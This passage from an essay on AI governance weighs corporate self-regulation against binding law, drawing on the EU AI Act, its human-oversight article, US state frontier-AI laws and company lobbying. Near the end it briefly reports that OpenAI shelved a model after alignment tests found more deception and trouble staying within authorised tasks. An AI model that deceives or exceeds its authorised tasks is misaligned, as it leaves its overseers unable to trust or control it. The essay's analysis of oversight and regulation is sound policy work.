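A developer might, for instance, invite a thousand randomly chosen citizens to vote on how its model should discuss immigration. If someone argues that this makes a law unnecessary, Ferretti has a good reply: the citizens only advised the company, which chose the question, can ignore the result and need never ask again. His position is weaker on the questions that law leaves open. No statute will settle how a model should answer every contested question, and a free society probably wouldn't want one to. Someone at the company must choose a default. Telling that person to support just institutions doesn't help much, while the direct view offers at least some guidance.

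### Filling the gaps that states leave

Ferretti also has rivals who think companies should do more voluntarily, or that private bodies should do more of the regulating. Their main ideas predate his article, so they are competing positions rather than replies to it.

Political corporate social responsibility, which Ferretti lists among his article's keywords, is the view that companies should take on some government tasks that states cannot or will not perform. Its best-known defenders, the management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, argue that globalisation has left many harms outside any effective law, because companies operate across borders and states mostly don't. A company often has the money, staff and local presence to act, and if it waits for a competent state to appear, people it could have protected will be harmed. Scherer and Palazzo want companies to justify their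 decisions in open debate with campaigners and the people affected, rather than simply being trusted to choose well.

This is a strong case in a country where the government is the danger. If a regime orders a chatbot company to hand over dissidents' conversations, obeying the law would make the company an accomplice. Ferretti accepts that private agents' duties grow when governments are unjust, so he doesn't ask for obedience here. But his ranking still creates a problem, because he wants companies to try first to make the government more legitimate, and a foreign company that sets out to reform another country's politics is using the kind of unaccountable power that worries him. Refusing the order and protecting the data looks more modest and more useful.

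Ferretti can respond by raising the question of accountability. Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty, whom Hadfield and Clark cite in their discussion of industry standards, argued against Scherer and Palazzo in 2018 that a company that helps to set standards becomes an authority over others, when the aim was to make it accountable to them. Hussain and Moriarty would therefore remove companies from any policymaking role in political CSR. Their argument helps Ferretti against his rivals, but it also casts doubt on his own advice that companies should help lawmakers write regulation. He could reply that supplying information is different from making decisions, but the two are hard to separate in practice when only the companies understand the technology.

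A related view is that companies have some duties whatever governments do. In *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) argues that platforms have a moral duty to moderate content, including an especially strict duty not to amplify wrongful speech, because amplifying it makes them complicit in the harm. He thinks defenders of moderation can answer the charge of private censorship. His argument is a serious challenge to Ferretti's treatment of Facebook, since a platform should stop helping to spread a call to murder even if no law requires it. But the duty is clearest where almost everyone agrees that the speech is wrong. A platform that accepts this duty still has to decide which of the disputed posts about immigrants and crime are wrongful, so Ferretti's question about who should decide remains open.

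### Ethics beyond compliance

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology, distinguishes hard ethics, which helps to shape the law, from soft ethics, which concerns what people should do "over and above the existing regulation". *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes this phrase from Floridi and takes up soft ethics as a guide to the daily work of AI practitioners.

Much good conduct goes beyond what the law requires. Two hospitals might comply with every rule on diagnostic software while only one explains to patients how the software affected their treatment. Law is also better at stopping bad uses of a technology than at prompting good ones. According to Syndicate, which hosted a symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Ugo Pagallo's contribution draws attention to Floridi's worry about underuse, where fear or ignorance leads people to forgo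 a technology's benefits, and to Floridi's view that soft ethics is the main remedy. A hospital that leaves a life-saving program unused may have broken no law, and it would be odd to prosecute it.

Ferretti can accept nearly all of this, because soft ethics is one use of the freedom that the division of moral labor leaves to private agents. Floridi does not defend self-regulation as a replacement for law either. In a December 2021 article for techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, he judged that self-regulation had failed. He cited the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and Google's short-lived AI ethics council, on which he had sat, and he called Facebook's Oversight Board an anachronism. Soft ethics means doing more than the law requires, so the danger is that a company in an unregulated market will use the term for whatever minimum it sets itself.

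Ferretti offers companies less help once good laws exist, because his advice is then to respect them. But a company may lawfully design a chatbot companion that makes lonely customers reluctant to log off. He could say that any law permitting this is inadequate, but if every unkind product counts as a failure of law, companies get little guidance from the idea of adequate regulation.

### Private rules and the advantage of speed

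Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, present the practical case for private rules. Drawing on earlier writers, they point out that any organisation can start a soft-law programme, revise it when the technology changes and apply it in several countries at once. A legislature needs a majority to act, and its authority is mostly limited to its own country. They also acknowledge that soft law lacks effective enforcement and may even justify bad behaviour faster than formal regulation would, and that it therefore depends on giving companies the right incentives.

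If insurers refused to cover AI products without a safety certificate, or large customers refused to buy them, a voluntary standard could become hard to avoid even without legislation. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) adds that several large technology companies have taken concrete steps to act on their ethical commitments, though it claims only that self-regulation can fill gaps "at least in the interim".

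Ferretti already allows for the interim before binding regulation, so the speed of self-regulation does not refute him. Market pressure also tends to protect people in the market. Employers buy hiring software, so an applicant it wrongly rejects has no purchase to withhold. Hemphill and Longstreet themselves report research suggesting that industry self-regulation has the most potential when government oversees it.

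A law that makes things worse is a harder problem for Ferretti. Suppose an industry body improves its safety test every six months, and parliament then writes one version into a statute that it doesn't revisit for eight years. Companies would comply more reliably, but with a worse test. Parliament could let an agency update the details, but the agency would need enough expertise to keep up. Alpsancar also grants that self-regulation is quick, and takes up the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's suggestion that society treat new technologies as social experiments. Alpsancar proposes provisional rules and time to learn from the results. This fits Ferretti's view quite well, since public institutions could run the experiments.

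### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want to combine public authority with private expertise. They first circulated their proposal for regulatory markets in 2019 and published a fuller version in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. The government would first set an outcome. This could be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. Private regulators would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one, and the government would audit the regulators.

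A private regulator for banks might build its own machine-learning tools and require its clients to let it sample their transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce such tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. A regulator could also hold licences in many countries, which would make it easier to oversee companies that operate across borders. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme could well cover, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the proposal is much stricter than self-regulation, because no company could opt out.

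Much of this is compatible with Ferretti's argument. Regulatory markets are arguably a form of hard regulation, since elected governments would choose the goals and the law would compel companies to take part.

Regulators could interpret a word like "unjustifiable" differently. One might test hiring software for calibration and another for predictive equality, and an employer could hire whichever regulator its software would satisfy. Private organizations would then again be choosing between two ideas of fairness. Regulators that depend on clients' fees also have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies showed before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Government audits are meant to prevent this, but good audits require some of the technical knowledge that the government lacked in the first place.

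That difficulty does little to help Ferretti's case, because a public inspectorate that doesn't understand the software would not secure reliable compliance either. His argument gives good reasons for the public to set the goals and enforce them, but no strong reason for civil servants to do the testing.

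## Do the AI laws made since 2021 bear him out?

The EU AI Act became law three years after Ferretti's article appeared, and several American states have since passed AI laws of their own. These laws show how far governments have met his standards of legitimacy, stable compliance and efficiency. The verdicts below apply his standards but are not his own.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council's *Timeline*.

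The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores loan applicants or marks exams. Their makers must meet requirements for things such as data quality and human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly face disclosure rules, and the Act leaves the rest almost unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

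A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for using a banned practice and up to €300 million for most other breaches.

The duties start at different times. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026.

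| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
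| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, set the last two dates. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months from August 2026, and those for AI inside products by twelve months from August 2027. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original deadlines.

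### From a guideline to an article of law

Human oversight was an AI ethics principle before it was a legal duty. In April 2019 experts appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. The first was "human agency and oversight". The experts suggested that a person might intervene in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether to use it at all. In July 2020 they added a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves, though no law required them to use it.

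*Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, is much more specific. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The employer's staff must be able to understand its limits, interpret its rankings, override them and stop the program. The maker must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

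When the principle became law, it gained a duty-holder and a penalty but covered less. The guidelines addressed AI systems in general, while Article 14 covers only high-risk ones. Its two-person check also does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An asylum seeker whom a camera has misidentified arguably needs that check more than most people do.

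Article 14 is still quite vague in places. A recruiter with 2,000 applications and one afternoon can override the ranking, but probably won't do so often. It is unclear whether that counts as effective oversight, because the article doesn't specify how much time or authority the recruiter needs. So the difficulty Mittelstadt described, of turning a principle into a specification, now arises in the law. Maclure and Morin-Martel's point about procedures inside organisations also applies, since a stop button is little use to an employee who would get in trouble for pressing it.

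Wagner complained in 2018 that the Commission was writing ethics guidelines instead of enforcing rights. The guidelines did not prevent a law, and several of their requirements reappeared in it. But Article 14 is among the postponed duties and will not bind the makers of hiring software until December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the experts published their list.

### Legitimacy and the standards committees

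At first sight, the Act does well on legitimacy. Voters elect the Parliament directly, and the Council's ministers answer to national parliaments or electorates. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament passed the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The elected bodies also amended the proposal. They added the ninth ban after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and restored a duty on companies to register in a public database any systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Elected bodies don't normally vote on or amend company codes of ethics.

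The Commission, however, has asked two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical detail in standards for high-risk AI. A company that follows a standard published in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. It may try to prove compliance another way, but following the standard will usually be cheaper and safer.

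This matters most where the technical choice is also a moral one. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which of the two fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute, calibration or predictive equality, they should use. If a standard favours one of them, a committee will have decided a question that the Parliament left open, and the decision will affect millions of applicants. Committee members mostly come from organisations that can spare an expert for several years, which favours large companies over the people the software scores.

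Parliaments cannot write every test themselves, and they should not vote on details such as the format of a log file. It would be reasonable to leave measurement to the committees and keep choices between people's interests for elected bodies, but the Act does not draw that line. The European Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses and the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, according to its help pages for the Act. These powers are easier to defend than the committees' powers, because the Parliament and the Council granted them and can object to how the Commission uses them.

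In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues make the more radical criticism that corporate lobbying and a preference for markets have shaped the Act, leading it to put growth ahead of justice and to address harm to individual users more than harm to whole groups. The complaint about the Act's priorities doesn't show that it fails Ferretti's standard of legitimacy, which concerns how lawmakers decide, because a fair vote can produce a law that favours growth. The charge about lobbying does bear on his standard, since a vote is less fair if one side has far more access to lawmakers. But Ericson and colleagues also mention strong corporate resistance to the Act, which suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted.

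### Compliance, with the clock stopped

The fines are large enough to worry any company, and on paper they meet Ferretti's demand for rules that people can rely on. But someone turned down by hiring software in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules.

Even after December 2027, the new requirements will not cover every hiring program. A company that lawfully put a program on the market before that date can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software changes often, so many products will lose this protection fairly soon, but the rule still gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

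Delay also weakens the assurance that a law is meant to give honest companies, because a binding rule solves the problem of undercutting only if companies believe the date. Suppose one developer spent two years preparing for August 2026 while its rival did nothing, expecting a postponement. The rival was right and saved the money. Next time, the first developer may wait as well.

The omnibus also softened one general duty. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level, so a short course might be enough in a small firm.

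The Act is still more binding than a voluntary code. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and a company can't drop the high-risk rules the way Google dropped its ethics board. However, lawmakers have already postponed those rules and could do so again.

### Did the rules arrive in time?

They did not, at least for high-risk systems. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Several member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The omnibus gives both delays as reasons for the new dates.

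Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the problem is the Act itself, which demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the omnibus gave Brussels more time but made changes that were "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face the same difficulties in 2027. Her explanation is compatible with the official one, since demanding requirements take longer to turn into standards. But the delay does not show that the requirements are wrong, because standards for something as contested as bias would probably take years under a lighter law too.

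Lawmakers moved faster on other parts of the AI Act. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the Parliament and the Council added one before they passed the Act. They agreed on a ninth ban in May 2026, and it applied by December. A ban on a particular use is easier to write than a test of whether a hiring program is accurate enough.

So the Act is weak evidence that governments regulate AI efficiently. This weakens Ferretti's argument less than it might seem, because his point about efficiency mainly concerned how society shares AI's gains and losses, which the Act leaves to national governments.

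### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes ways to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and others. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act.

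Despite its refusal, Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Under pure self-regulation, it would have had no further obligation. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for both signatories and non-signatories. It also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when setting a fine, which presumably helps companies that have kept them.

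The code is weaker than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament and Council, it has "limited legal effect" and gives no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that has been judged adequate. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so the code serves in their place.

Ferretti could be fairly comfortable with this, because companies contribute knowledge that the Commission lacks and the duty itself doesn't depend on their goodwill. Whether the code protects anyone will depend on how well the Commission can check what signatories tell it. The omnibus urges the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests the office doesn't yet have them.

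### Three American states

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

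The laws passed quickly and require much less than the EU does. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that New York covers and trivial for the largest. The reporting deadlines and audits may matter more, because they reveal information that companies would otherwise keep private.

The state requires a company to write a safety framework that the public can read, but mostly leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the framework is still largely the company's own work. This is an advance on the guidelines that Hagendorff studied as far as compliance is concerned, but the company's legitimacy is closer to that of the honest lender that chose its own definition of fairness and kept to it.

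### Companies that help to write the law

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. Anthropic's effort appears to follow Ferretti's advice to put helping lawmakers ahead of self-regulation.

Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The organisations that evaluate models would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which may be very hard to prove before anything has gone wrong. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

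Comparing Anthropic's text with the law that would probably pass without it is a more useful way to tell help from capture than examining the company's motives. Anthropic could sincerely want a safer industry and also prefer rules that suit it. The bill looks like help if the alternative is no federal law, but if the alternative is the stronger bill, it could take support away from something better. The override of state laws can also be read both ways. One national rule would spare developers from facing different rules in different states, and Ferretti favours rules that bind competitors equally. But it could also cancel stricter duties that state legislatures have already passed, and a company that only wanted a minimum standard could have left the states free to exceed it.

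The secrecy counts against the bill on Ferretti's own terms, even though lobbyists circulate private drafts all the time, because he wants companies to make government more legitimate. Lawmakers can use a company's expertise and still have opponents check it if those opponents can see the draft, but here they saw it only because it leaked.

Companies also try to influence who becomes a lawmaker. AI industry campaign groups spent money on the November 2026 midterm elections and did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well, as Transformer reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the spending did not obviously buy a friendlier Congress. Campaign spending is still much harder to defend as help to lawmakers than supplying a draft bill, because an advertisement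 gives them no technical knowledge they lacked.

### What companies did without being told

Some recent company conduct supports self-regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure.

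It is also a single decision, and OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders cannot know how many other models, at OpenAI or elsewhere, failed similar tests and went on sale anyway. Ferretti's objection that people should not have to depend on such restraint still applies.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities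 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

An agreement among all the leading laboratories would ease their fear of losing ground to a more reckless rival, which one company's promise cannot do. But a laboratory could leave when it thought it was about to win, and one that never joined would not be bound by it. A few companies would also be deciding for everyone else how capable AI may become, which raises Ferretti's question about legitimacy on a far larger scale than Facebook's moderation rules do.
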